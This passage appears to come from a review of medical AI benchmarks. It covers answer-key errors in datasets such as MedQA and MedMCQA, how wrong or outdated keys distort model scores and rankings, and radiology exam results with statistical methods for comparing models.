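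To assess the reasoning behind the answers, Hirano and colleagues also had two radiologists rate four models' replies to the 92 questions from 2024 on a scale from 1 to 5. The radiologists did not know which model had written which reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro received median ratings of 4 and 5 from the two raters, o3 received 4 and 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 3 from both, and GPT-4 Turbo received 2. One question concerned a man in his thirties who had briefly had trouble speaking. Gemini and o3 both identified small calcifications in the tumour and very little uptake of contrast medium, and they correctly chose oligodendroglioma. GPT-4 Turbo chose lymphoma and put the tumour on the wrong side of the brain. The ratings add information that the chosen option alone cannot give, but they are not fully independent of the answer key, because one of the two raters had also helped to set it.

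Requiring unanimity protects the key against one radiologist's slip, but it probably leaves an easier set of questions. Suppose a panel agrees on 80 of 100 questions and splits on the other 20. A model gets 75% of the agreed questions right and would get 50% of the disputed ones right according to the official key. The reported score would be 75%, but the model would score 70% on the whole examination. Candidates answer all 100 questions, so it would be unfair to compare their results with the model's 75%.

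The reported score also does not show that experienced radiologists in this example could not agree on a fifth of the examination, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model in practice. Some of those questions may be badly written, but others may show findings that radiologists interpret differently, and these could be used to test whether a model's answers reflect that uncertainty. Even when all three radiologists agree, the key may be wrong because they can share a misconception. Only the society could check their answers against the official ones.

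### What physicians found when they relabelled MedQA

The most thorough check of a popular dataset comes from Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Med-Gemini family of medical models. One of these models scored 91.1% on MedQA. To find out how many of its errors were really errors in the test, the researchers recruited 18 US primary care physicians to check all 1,273 test questions. At least three physicians independently reviewed each question, in two steps.

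In the first step, the physician saw the question and its four options without the key, and chose one or more suitable answers or said that none was suitable. The physician also reported whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result, and whether having it might change the answer. In the second step, the physician saw the key and could change their answer.

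The physicians answered each question before seeing its key, because a physician who sees the key first may not notice that a question cannot be answered without its missing X-ray. They then saw the key and could reconsider, since otherwise an ordinary mistake would look like an error in the dataset. The researchers counted a vote for a wrong key only if the physician still rejected the keyed answer after seeing it. For example, if the key to the adrenal nodule question from the first section wrongly listed metastasis, a physician who picked adenoma and kept that answer after seeing the key would have voted against the key.

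To combine the votes, the researchers repeatedly drew committees of three from each question's ratings and averaged the results. When they required a unanimous committee, the shares of faulty questions were:

| Fault | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one correct answer | 0.7% | 9 |
| Total | 7.4% | 94 |

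Unanimity is a strict requirement. When a majority vote was enough, the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. The true share of faulty questions probably lies between the two figures and depends on how many doctors must object before a question counts as faulty.

The physicians' answers also show how uncertain the reference standard is. Before the physicians saw the key, any two of them gave answers to the same question that overlapped by only about 50% on average. Afterwards the overlap rose to about 75%. Some had probably made a mistake and recognised the right answer in the key, since primary care physicians cannot be experts in every specialty that MedQA covers. Others may have deferred to the key, and to the extent that they did, the 2.9% figure is too low. But the physicians spent only a little over four minutes on the average question, and nobody told them to look anything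 up, so three of them could also have wrongly rejected a correct key.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell whether a key is wrong when doctors disagree with it. For this dataset, clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, selected so that a version of GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong according to the key. Each clinician agreed with the key on between 50.7% and 58.8% of the questions. On 97 questions, neither of the two main clinicians gave the keyed answer. The key may have been wrong, the question may have been too hard for both of them, or they may have followed British practice where MedQA expects American practice. Disagreement from two doctors is a good reason to review a question, but not enough to change its answer.

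Other reviews give examples or smaller counts. *Medmarks* includes physicians' comments on malformed, ambiguous and unanswerable questions in four datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA. The comments show that these faults occur in more than one dataset, but not how common they are. For *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a set of 862 hard questions from eight existing datasets and had four medical students check them. The students removed 21 questions: five with wrong answers, five with too little clinical context and 11 that were clinically irrelevant. One of the wrong answers concerned a textbook fact, the cranial nerve that controls chewing. The count is probably low, because at least two students had to agree that a question was faulty before it was removed, and students may hesitate to overrule a published answer.

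A single review also tends to miss errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports more invalid questions in two general mathematics benchmarks that another team had already systematically revised. Some of the faults it looked for were in the marking program rather than the key, such as a program that accepts only "4" and rejects "4.00". The Medmarks team ran into a similar problem with multiple-choice questions, where models chose the right option but lost the mark because of how they formatted their reply.

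### Questions that every model gets wrong

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often start with the ones that good models miss. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did this as part of a larger study, *From Small to Large*, which tested fourteen models from six providers on 3,076 questions in September 2026. Twelve of the models formed six pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same provider. The researchers left the other two, extra models of known size, out of most of the analysis.

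The questions came from four datasets: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 303 from Medbullets and 500 from PubMedQA. PubMedQA gives the model a research paper's abstract and asks whether the answer to the paper's question is yes, no or maybe; it is not based on an examination. The researchers used the same prompt for every model. Besides the usual multiple-choice test, they ran one without the options, which sharply lowered every model's score, and one that asked models to reconstruct the questions from the options alone. Later sections cover both experiments.

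All twelve main models answered the same 1,448 questions (47%) correctly and missed the same 107 (3.5%). On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. If each model had picked at random among the wrong options, that would have happened on only about 20 of them, so something must have drawn the models to the same answer.

Sometimes the question itself was faulty. One MedMCQA question about a child's molar had garbled options, one of which read "All buccal cusp are fo same size". Another question referred to a figure that the dataset does not contain. In a third, two of the options were cut off, and all the models chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the keyed answer was to check the pulse. The answers to PubMedQA questions often depended on whether a cautious finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". Of the 107 questions, 90 came from MedMCQA and PubMedQA,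 12 from MedQA and five from Medbullets.

However, agreement among models does not prove that a key is wrong. The models learned from overlapping collections of web text, so they can pick up the same popular misconception or outdated advice. A good distractor may also attract models for the same reason it attracts half-prepared candidates. Even when almost all of the strongest candidates choose an answer other than the keyed one, NBME consults a content expert before changing the key.

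Nananukul and Kejriwal did not have clinicians to settle the matter, so they used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as an auditor. It examined 612 questions: the 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from those that every model got right. It did not know which group a question belonged to or what the models had answered. It first chose its own answer and then judged the key. A second reviewer, with instructions to defend the key, re-examined each objection, and only objections that survived this step counted. The results were:

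| Judgement | Missed by all (107) | Leading models disagree (445) | Solved by all (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Outdated key | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Another answer equally defensible | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 24 | 39 | 0 |
| Total flagged | 65 | 60 | 0 |

The auditor, also a language model, flagged 61% of the questions that every model missed, but marked the key as simply wrong in only 17%. It upheld the key on 35 (37%) of the 94 questions where at least eight models had agreed on a different answer. The auditor could share the other models' mistakes, in which case even fewer questions would be faulty.

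The results of these audits differ so much partly because the researchers selected the questions differently:

| Audit | Questions examined | Reviewers | Wrong key | Any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saab and colleagues | All of MedQA's test set | Physicians | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| KorMedMCQA | Missed by at least two of three models | Health professionals | 2% | 6% |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Leading models disagree | AI model | 0.9% | 13% |
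| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Missed by all twelve models | AI model | 17% | 61% |

Only the first row gives an estimated error rate for a whole dataset. The last row is mostly useful for deciding which questions clinicians should check first. Medical datasets do not seem to have unusually high error rates. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work that found errors in at least 3.3% of labels, on average, across ten common machine-learning test sets, and in an estimated 6.5% of questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

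### How wrong keys change scores and rankings

A small formula shows what wrong keys do to a score. Let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong key. On the sound items, which make up a share $1-e$ of the test, the model earns a mark by answering correctly, and it does so at a rate $a$. On the wrongly keyed items, it earns a mark only by choosing the same wrong option as the key, at a rate $m$. Adding the two parts gives

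$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

Now take a test of 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key ($e = 0.05$), and two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound items ($a$) | 98% | 96% |
| Rate of matching wrong keys ($m$) | 10% | 50% |
| Marks from 950 sound items | 931 | 912 |
| Marks from 50 wrongly keyed items | 5 | 25 |
| Score | 93.6% | 93.7% |

Model A is better at medicine, but model B scores one mark higher overall because it gets 20 more marks than model A on the faulty items and 19 fewer on the sound ones.

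A model could reach a high $m$ by memorising the test. If its training data contained the questions and their published answers, it may reproduce the wrong answers as readily as the right ones. It could also learn a question bank's mistakes indirectly, from other questions by the same authors, or learn outdated advice from the old textbooks they used. A model that works out each answer from sound medical knowledge would rarely match a wrong key. Memorisation therefore raises the score on questions the model could not otherwise answer, and also earns it marks for errors that a more knowledgeable model would avoid.

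Whether a ranking reverses depends on how close the models are. If B matches wrong keys 40 percentage points more often than A, as in the example, it can make up a deficit in real accuracy of up to 2.1 points when 5% of keys are wrong. With the 2.9% that Saab and colleagues found in MedQA, it can make up only 1.2 points, and A would keep its lead. But the four best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study were within 0.7 points of one another on MedQA, close enough that wrong keys could easily decide their order.

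By the same formula, a model that always gives the medically correct answer scores only 95% if 5% of the keys are wrong. To score 97%, even a model that gets every correctly keyed question right has to match 40% of the wrong keys. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore come from matching more wrong keys rather than from giving more medically correct answers.

Nobody has measured $m$ directly for most models, but the MedQA relabelling gives a rough indication. When Saab and colleagues removed the questions with missing information or wrong keys, Med-Gemini's accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8%. Those percentages imply that the model gave the keyed answer to about four-fifths of the removed questions, a high share for questions that three physicians had judged unsound. Med-Gemini had been trained on about 10,000 other MedQA questions and could search the web during the test,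 so it may have learned patterns in the question banks or found their answers. There are also more innocent explanations. Many of the removed questions lacked a figure but had a correct key that the model could guess from the text, and the physicians may have misjudged some questions.

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking the same, except that one DeepSeek model moved ahead of another it had tied with. This is reassuring about errors in the key that the models do not share. The 107 questions that every model missed could not have affected the ranking, because every model lost the same number of marks on them. But errors that models had memorised would mostly be among the questions they appeared to get right, and the auditor saw only 60 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models solved.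 It found no fault in those 60, but with a sample that small, up to about 5% of the keys in that group could still be wrong.

Wrong keys do more damage when developers also use them for training. Ye and colleagues trained a model to calculate clinical scores, and its measured accuracy was 62.6% when trained on MedCalc-Bench's original answers and 71.4% when trained on the recalculated ones. A model trained on faulty answers learns to repeat them, and a test with the same faults will then mark them correct.

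### Keys that go out of date

A correct key can also become wrong a few years later. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national advice on screening, recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 50 and left the decision to individual women in their forties. In 2024 it lowered the starting age to 40. Suppose a question from 2018 asks what to recommend to a healthy 44-year-old woman at average risk. The correct answer in 2018 was to discuss her preferences, so if the key hasn't been updated, a model that follows the current advice and recommends a mammogram would be marked wrong.

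Examining bodies deal with outdated answers by reviewing old items and retiring them. Datasets rarely have such a system, and some of MedMCQA's questions come from examinations held in 2001. A fixed key keeps scores from 2022 and 2026 comparable, but it increasingly penalizes models with up-to-date knowledge. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by giving each key a date and reporting separate scores for questions that depend on guidelines.

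PubHealthBench, one of the datasets in Medmarks, tests knowledge of British public health guidance. Its developers collected all the source documents from the government's website on 8 January 2025, so later users can check which documents have changed since then. But most examination questions do not name the guideline behind the answer, so anyone checking them must first work out which one the question's author had in mind.

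Outdated keys seem to be uncommon so far. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled only three of its 125 flagged questions as outdated, although it may have classed others as wrong or ambiguous. Correct answers also differ between countries. The reviewers for KorMedMCQA found that models sometimes misapplied protocols that exist only in the Korean healthcare system. These are real errors on a Korean licensing examination, but they are less informative for a company that wants to know how well its model understands medicine in general.

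### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Many disputed keys are not plainly wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 125 questions and judged the key wrong in 22, another answer equally defensible in 37, and the question ambiguous or otherwise flawed in 63. Physicians also sometimes chose more than one answer to a MedQA question. After Saab and colleagues removed questions with missing information or wrong keys, physicians who had seen the key still chose an average of 1.12 options per question. Most MedQA questions ask for the "best" or "most likely" answer, and doctors can agree on all the facts of a case but disagree about the best next step.

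Marking with a single key treats such a disagreement as if one side had made a mistake. A model that picks the second defensible answer scores zero, the same as one that picks a dangerous option. Removing the question avoids this unfairness but has the drawback described above for the Japanese study.

Script concordance tests offer another solution. They describe a patient, add a new piece of information and ask how much it raises or lowers the likelihood of a diagnosis, or how it affects a decision about tests or treatment. The candidate answers on a five-point scale. A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same question, and their most common answer earns a full mark. Other answers earn partial credit in proportion to how many clinicians chose them. If six of ten clinicians say "more likely", three say "no change" and one says "less likely", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17.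 Medmarks includes 750 such questions.

This method keeps the experts' disagreement in the score. It needs a fairly large panel, since one unusual opinion among three clinicians would carry too much weight. It also rewards agreement with the panel, which may be wrong. Researchers who have only three radiologists could still publish the disputed questions with all three answers and report the model's results on them separately. Readers could then see whether the model's answers match those of the majority, the minority or none of the radiologists.

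## Scoring studies: what models get on radiology and licensing examinations

Models' scores on radiology examinations have risen substantially since 2023. Telling which of two current models is better is much harder, because most studies used fewer than 400 questions and several used about 100.

### Radiology scores from 2023 and 2024

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in these early studies. On the Toronto team's 150 questions, GPT-4 scored 81% and GPT-3.5 scored 69%. The improvement came entirely from higher-order questions, where accuracy rose from 60% to 81%. On lower-order questions, accuracy fell from 84% to 80%. RSNA reported that GPT-4 also missed 12 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

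GPT-4 did less well on Japan's radiology specialist examination. *Performance evaluation of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Bard on the official board examination* tested the three models between May and July 2023 on 103 questions from the 2022 examination. GPT-4 got 65% right, the older ChatGPT 41% and Google's Bard 39%. The radiology society does not disclose its pass mark, so the researchers used 65% as a reference. In the real examination, 232 of 247 candidates passed. If the true mark was near 65%, GPT-4 was about level with the weakest candidates who passed.

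GPT-4 answered 80% of the lower-order Japanese questions correctly but only 45% of the higher-order ones. On the Toronto questions, it did equally well on both types. The Japanese questions had five options rather than four, and 17 of them required choosing two correct answers, so the two sets differ in more than language.

*Performance of ChatGPT on the Brazilian Radiology and Diagnostic Imaging and Mammography* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three Brazilian board examinations without images: general radiology, mammography and neuroradiology. The pass mark was 60%. With the prompt that suited each model best, GPT-4 passed all three and GPT-3.5 passed two.

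The widest gap between a model and human candidates was on the European Diploma in Radiology. In *Generative pre-trained transformer 4o (GPT-4o) in solving text-based multiple response questions*, 26 medical students put 52 recall questions to GPT-4o in October 2024 and submitted its answers as their own. The submissions averaged 82.1%, compared with 49.4% for the 42 real candidates.

These are not simple percentages of correct answers. Each question has five options, of which one to four are correct, and the score for a question is

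$$\frac{\text{correct options chosen}}{\text{all correct options}} - \frac{\text{wrong options chosen}}{\text{all wrong options}}$$

with a minimum of zero. If three options are correct and a candidate ticks two of them, the score is 0.67. Ticking one of the two wrong options as well reduces it to 0.17. Candidates ticked 2.1 options per question on average and GPT-4o ticked 2.7, and the researchers suspect that fear of the penalty held the candidates back. Caution can explain only part of the gap, though, because GPT-4o also ticked fewer wrong options than the candidates did.

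### The American in-training examination

The American College of Radiology's in-training examination, the DXIT, has the longest series of results. Published average scores are also available for residents at each stage of training. American doctors count their training in postgraduate years (PGY), and radiology residents usually start the specialty in PGY-2, after a general year.

Payne, Purohit and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of GPT-4 on the American College of Radiology In-training Examination*, gave GPT-4 the 2022 examination. It scored 58.5%, between the averages for PGY-2 residents (52.8%) and PGY-3 residents (61.9%). It got 80% of text questions right but only 45% of those with images. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, did not improve accuracy.

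*Performance of GPT-4 with Vision on Text- and Image-based ACR Diagnostic Radiology* (2024) used 377 retired questions and reported a higher total score of 65.3%. Most of the difference comes from the mix of questions. Images accompanied 60% of the questions in the 2022 examination but only 48% of this larger set. If GPT-4 had kept the accuracies that Payne and colleagues measured for each question type, it would have scored about 63% on the larger set. Its accuracy on image questions was similar in both studies (45% and 48%). Radiology Business' *Popular LLMs confidently fail at answering image-based board questions* describes another test, with 222 image questions from national boards, on which GPT-4o scored 59% and GPT-4 with vision 54%. Both improved significantly when they also received clinical information.

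The largest DXIT study is by Martini and colleagues, who in 2025 tested two models on all 1,136 publicly available questions. *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (Huang, Samvelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 73.5% and GPT-4 with vision 69.3%. Both scores are above the PGY-3 average of 61.9%, but that average comes from the 2022 examination alone. The comparison is fair only if the other thousand or so questions were as hard for residents as those from 2022.

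Later in 2025, some of Payne's team repeated their work with seven models and 106 questions. Young, Paloka and colleagues, in *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*, report scores from 34.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 71.7% for OpenAI's o1. They also calculated a "logic-adjusted" accuracy, which depends on the clinical reasoning as well as the chosen option. On this measure o1 scored 60.4%, losing 12 of its 76 correct answers. A model can evidently pick the right option for a poor reason, which an ordinary score does not show.

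Huang and colleagues published the most recent DXIT results in April 2026. They obtained the college's permission to use the 2022 examination and marked the answers with its official key. They tested five multimodal models on all 106 questions, once each, through the public chat interfaces:

| Model | Written (42) | With images (64) | All (106) | 95% interval for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.2% | 64.1% | 76.4% | 67.5–83.5% |
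| ChatGPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 60.9% | 72.6% | 63.5–80.2% |
| Bing Copilot (GPT-5) | 88.1% | 51.6% | 66.0% | 56.6–74.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 90.5% | 50.0% | 66.0% | 56.6–74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 46.9% | 65.1% | 55.6–73.5% |

Two further models took only the written questions. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 88.1%, and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, scored 83.3%.

The gap between written and image questions averaged 37 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second on written questions and last on image questions, where it did little better than GPT-4 had two years earlier. All five models' total scores are above the PGY-3 average, but three of the 95% intervals include it. Huang and colleagues suggest that progress among OpenAI's models may be levelling off, because ChatGPT-5.1's 72.6% is close to the 73.5% that Martini and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, since the two models answered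 different sets of questions and ChatGPT-5.1's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 80%.

### Other results from 2026

Studies that give several generations of a model the same questions show progress most clearly. *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology* used questions from three years of a Japanese board examination on imaging of the mouth and jaws. GPT-3.5 scored 40.3%, GPT-4 67.8% and GPT-5 76.5%, and GPT-5 exceeded the pass mark in every year.

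In a study from Turkey, *Large language models in radiology exams*, Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026) tested four models on 100 questions without images, drawn from a textbook and a revision book. Scores ranged from 84% for Grok 4 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also had the questions translated and tested ChatGPT-5 and Gemini in both English and Turkish. ChatGPT-5 scored 84% in English and 85% in Turkish, and Gemini scored 90% in English and 89% in Turkish.

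In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 answered 90% of English questions correctly but only 68% of Chinese ones. This does not necessarily contradict the result above, because the Chinese questions came from professional examinations and the English ones mostly from journal quizzes and a teaching website. The lower score could be due to harder questions, the model's weaker Chinese or both. The Turkish study isolates the effect of language because it used the same questions in each language.

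Of the 298 questions that Liu and colleagues used, 198 had images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98% on the text questions and 86% on the image questions, compared with 64% on the DXIT's image questions. Chance cannot easily explain the 22-point gap between the image scores, since the 95% intervals do not overlap, but several differences between the questions could. Liu and colleagues kept only images that two radiologists considered clear and diagnostic, and excluded questions that combined two kinds of scan. Many of their questions had also been on public websites with their answers, so the model may have seen them in training. Whatever the cause, a single examination cannot establish how accurate Gemini 3 Pro is on radiology images in general.

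*Performance of multimodal large language models* tested four models on 208 image questions on surgical anatomy, pathology and radiology, more than half of which had no answer options. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 75.5%, Gemini 2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.8% and Grok 4 34.6%. Differences this large are easy to detect, unlike those on the DXIT, but only 66 of the questions were about radiology.

None of these radiology studies includes a model released in 2026. Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, but they chose their commercial models in November 2025 and finished testing them by the end of January 2026. The scores are therefore about a year out of date and don't show how the current leading models perform.

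### Why 106 questions could not rank five models

Gemini 3 Pro answered 81 of 106 DXIT questions correctly, or 76.4%. On a different 106 questions from the same pool, it would probably have scored a little higher or lower. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy and $n$ the number of questions. Here it is $\sqrt{0.764 \times 0.236/106}$, or about 4.1 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is roughly eight points either way.

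Huang and colleagues used a refinement called the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, the numerator is 0.782 ± 0.083 and the denominator is 1.036, which gives an interval from 67.5% to 83.5%. The refinement matters most for small samples and extreme scores. Gemini 3 Pro got all ten nuclear medicine questions right, for which the simple formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. For most of the other topics with ten questions, the intervals are 40 to 55 points wide, so the study provides very little evidence about which branches of radiology a model performs best in.

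Overlapping intervals do not by themselves show that two models are equally good. All the models answered the same questions, and a paired comparison can use this. The Toronto results provide an example. GPT-4 got 17 more questions right than GPT-3.5 while losing 12, so it must have gained 29:

| | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 right** | 92 | 12 |
| **GPT-3.5 wrong** | 29 | 17 |

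The 109 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong don't help to separate them. If the models were equally good, the other 41 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(29-12)^2}{29+12} \approx 7.0$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so GPT-4's lead on these questions is unlikely to be luck.

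Cochran's Q test extends the same idea to three or more models. For the five models on the DXIT, Q was 5.07, below the 9.49 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Differences at least this large would arise 28% of the time among equally good models. Pairing usually makes a test more sensitive when models tend to miss the same questions, but here an unpaired test on the same totals gives nearly the same statistic, 5.01.

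The result does not show that the five models are equally good, only that 106 questions were too few to tell. Researchers can estimate in advance how many they need. For two models with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each tested on its own sample of questions, the number per model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

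| True accuracies | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 65% and 76% | about 270 |
| 73% and 76% | about 3,300 |
| 95% and 96% | about 6,700 |

The gap in the first row is close to the one between the bottom and top models on the DXIT, and detecting even that would take more than twice as many questions as the examination contains. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of questions required.

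Testing many models also raises the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. Bakhsh and Ageely compared seven models on their 120 student-level questions, which makes 21 possible pairs. If all seven were equally good and the 21 tests were independent, the chance of at least one pair differing significantly at the 5% level would be about two in three. The usual Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, giving a threshold of 0.24%. Claude 4's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, 87% to 75%, had a p-value of 1.1%. This would have been significant if only these two models had been tested, but it was not significant after the correction.

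A model's lead can reach statistical significance when there are more questions and the gap in scores is larger. Liu and colleagues also used paired tests and corrected for multiple comparisons. On their 298 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.9%, significantly higher than the other four models, which scored from 72.5% to 78.9%. They found no significant differences among those four.

### Licensing questions near the maximum

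The best models now correctly answer nearly all questions modelled on medical licensing examinations. *MedQA* (2026) is a public leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. At its last update, in April 2026, o1 was first with 96.5% and the top ten models were within 0.7 points of one another. A benchmark with scores this high and this close together is called saturated, and Vals AI has since archived the test and no longer runs it on new models.

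The order at the top also suggests saturation. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, still ranked above the much newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this is chance, since a score near 96% has a margin of error of about 0.8 points on the 2,000-question sample that Vals AI describes. Some of it probably comes from the wrong answer keys that Google's physicians found in 2.9% of MedQA's test questions.

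Separating a 95% model from a 96% model takes about 6,700 questions per model (last row of the sample-size table), and MedQA's US test set has 1,273. A paired comparison, in which both models answer the same questions, needs fewer. If only the first model is right on 2% of questions and only the second on 1%, about 2,400 questions are enough, which is still almost twice the size of the test set.

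Low scores on the leaderboard need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Cohere's Command R+ is at the bottom with 2.7%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Vals AI notes that the model often failed to put its answer in the required form and sometimes left out the letter, so its score reflects formatting more than medical knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83% on MedQA but only 35% on the DXIT questions that Young and colleagues used. Radiology images are harder for models, but a difference that large may also mean that something in the procedure prevented the model from answering.

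### Asking the same questions again

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, because it normally chooses its words partly at random and its developer may update it between tests. For *Evaluation of Reliability, Repeatability, Robustness, and Confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, researchers put the 150 Toronto questions to both models three times, with at least a month between the first two attempts and a week before the third:

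| | First | Second | Third | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4 | 80.6% | 78.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

The falls in accuracy could have been due to chance, although GPT-3.5's was close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). GPT-3.5's well-known score of 69%, just below the 70% pass mark, was the best of its three attempts, which averaged 64%. GPT-4 passed on every attempt.

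Total scores were more stable than individual answers. Payne and colleagues found the same on the DXIT, where GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers when they repeated the examination several months later, with no change in accuracy. Some answers changed from right to wrong, some from wrong to right, and some from one wrong option to another. These changes matter to a doctor who asks a question once, even if a researcher who only wants the total can ignore them.

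Researchers often summarise such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Newer models are not always perfectly repeatable either. Atlanoğlu and Gedik repeated their 100 questions after a week. ChatGPT-5 went from 85 correct to 89, with a kappa of 0.56 for whether its answers were right or wrong. About 90 questions were therefore either right both times or wrong both times. Two unrelated sets of answers with those totals would agree on about 77 questions, so $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.77)/(1 - 0.77) \approx 0.56$. By the same calculation, about 12 questions changed between right and wrong for Grok 4 and three for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

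After the third attempt at the Toronto questions, the researchers challenged every answer, right or wrong, up to three times with the message "Your answer choice is incorrect. Please choose a different option." GPT-3.5 changed its answer on 107 of the 150 questions and GPT-4 on 146. GPT-4 had got 115 right, so it must have changed at least 111 correct answers. But the second sentence of the challenge is an instruction, which a model that is good at following instructions would be expected to obey. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models changed their answers because they were told to or because they had become less certain of them.

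The models' confidence ratings were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on all 59 of its wrong answers, and GPT-4 did so on 27 of its 35. GPT-4 was wrong on eight of the nine answers it rated lower, but it gave lower ratings too rarely for them to catch most of its errors. In the DXIT study by Payne and colleagues, GPT-4's average confidence was 87% for correct answers and 84% for incorrect ones.

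Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty from variation in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The scores of the 26 European students who used GPT-4o had a standard deviation of only three points, which reflects how much its answers varied on the same 52 questions. With a thousand students, those 52 questions would still be a small sample of radiology.

### The effect of the prompt

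The Brazilian researchers tried five kinds of prompt: the bare question, a brief instruction, a long instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a prompt generated for each question. The brief instruction and the generated prompts worked best, and the long instruction consistently did worse. The choice of prompt affected GPT-4 less than it affected GPT-3.5.

A different prompt worked best in the study of 377 DXIT questions. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) raised its accuracy on text questions by 8.9 points over the original prompt and 6.8 points over a basic one. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No prompt made a significant difference on image questions. Step-by-step reasoning is unlikely to help if GPT-4 has misread the scan.

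Many newer models can reason step by step without being asked, so the reasoning setting now matters more than the prompt's wording. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.9% with reasoning on and 93.2% with it off, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 92.1% with it on and 76.0% with it off. If a paper names a model but not its setting, the score could vary by up to 16 points, more than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the five multimodal models on the DXIT.

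Researchers who try several prompts and report the best result will also overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose five prompts are equally good and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of three points. The highest score will then be about 3.5 points too high on average. This matters for borderline results. GPT-3.5, for example, scored exactly the 60% pass mark on the Brazilian mammography examination with one of the five prompts. A fairer method is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report the score on another.

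### Which doctors to compare with

GPT-4 scored 58.5% on 106 DXIT questions, which was above the average for residents in their first year of radiology and below the average for those in their second. The 95% interval, 49% to 67%, includes both averages, so the score can't reliably place GPT-4 at either level.

In the Turkish results, how well a model compares with residents depends on their year of training. First-year residents averaged 58.7%, second-year residents 66.0% and third-year residents 75.8%, so a model that scored 70% would have beaten the first two groups' averages but not the third's. The groups were also small. Atlanoğlu and Gedik had 18 volunteers, and the numbers of answers they report imply seven in the first year, three in the second and eight in the third. Their statistical test treated the 300 second-year answers as independent, but three people who happened to be strong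 or weak could shift that average considerably.

Residents and models also take these tests under different conditions. The Turkish residents had no stake in the result, while the European candidates did, and many who sit the European examination are not native English speakers. A total score can also combine different results on written and image questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the DXIT, answering nearly all the written questions correctly but missing about a third of the image questions. The published resident averages cover the whole examination, so it is unclear whether residents of any year have a similar pattern, and a resident who scores 62% may well read scans better than a model that scores 76%.

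### From a score to a conclusion

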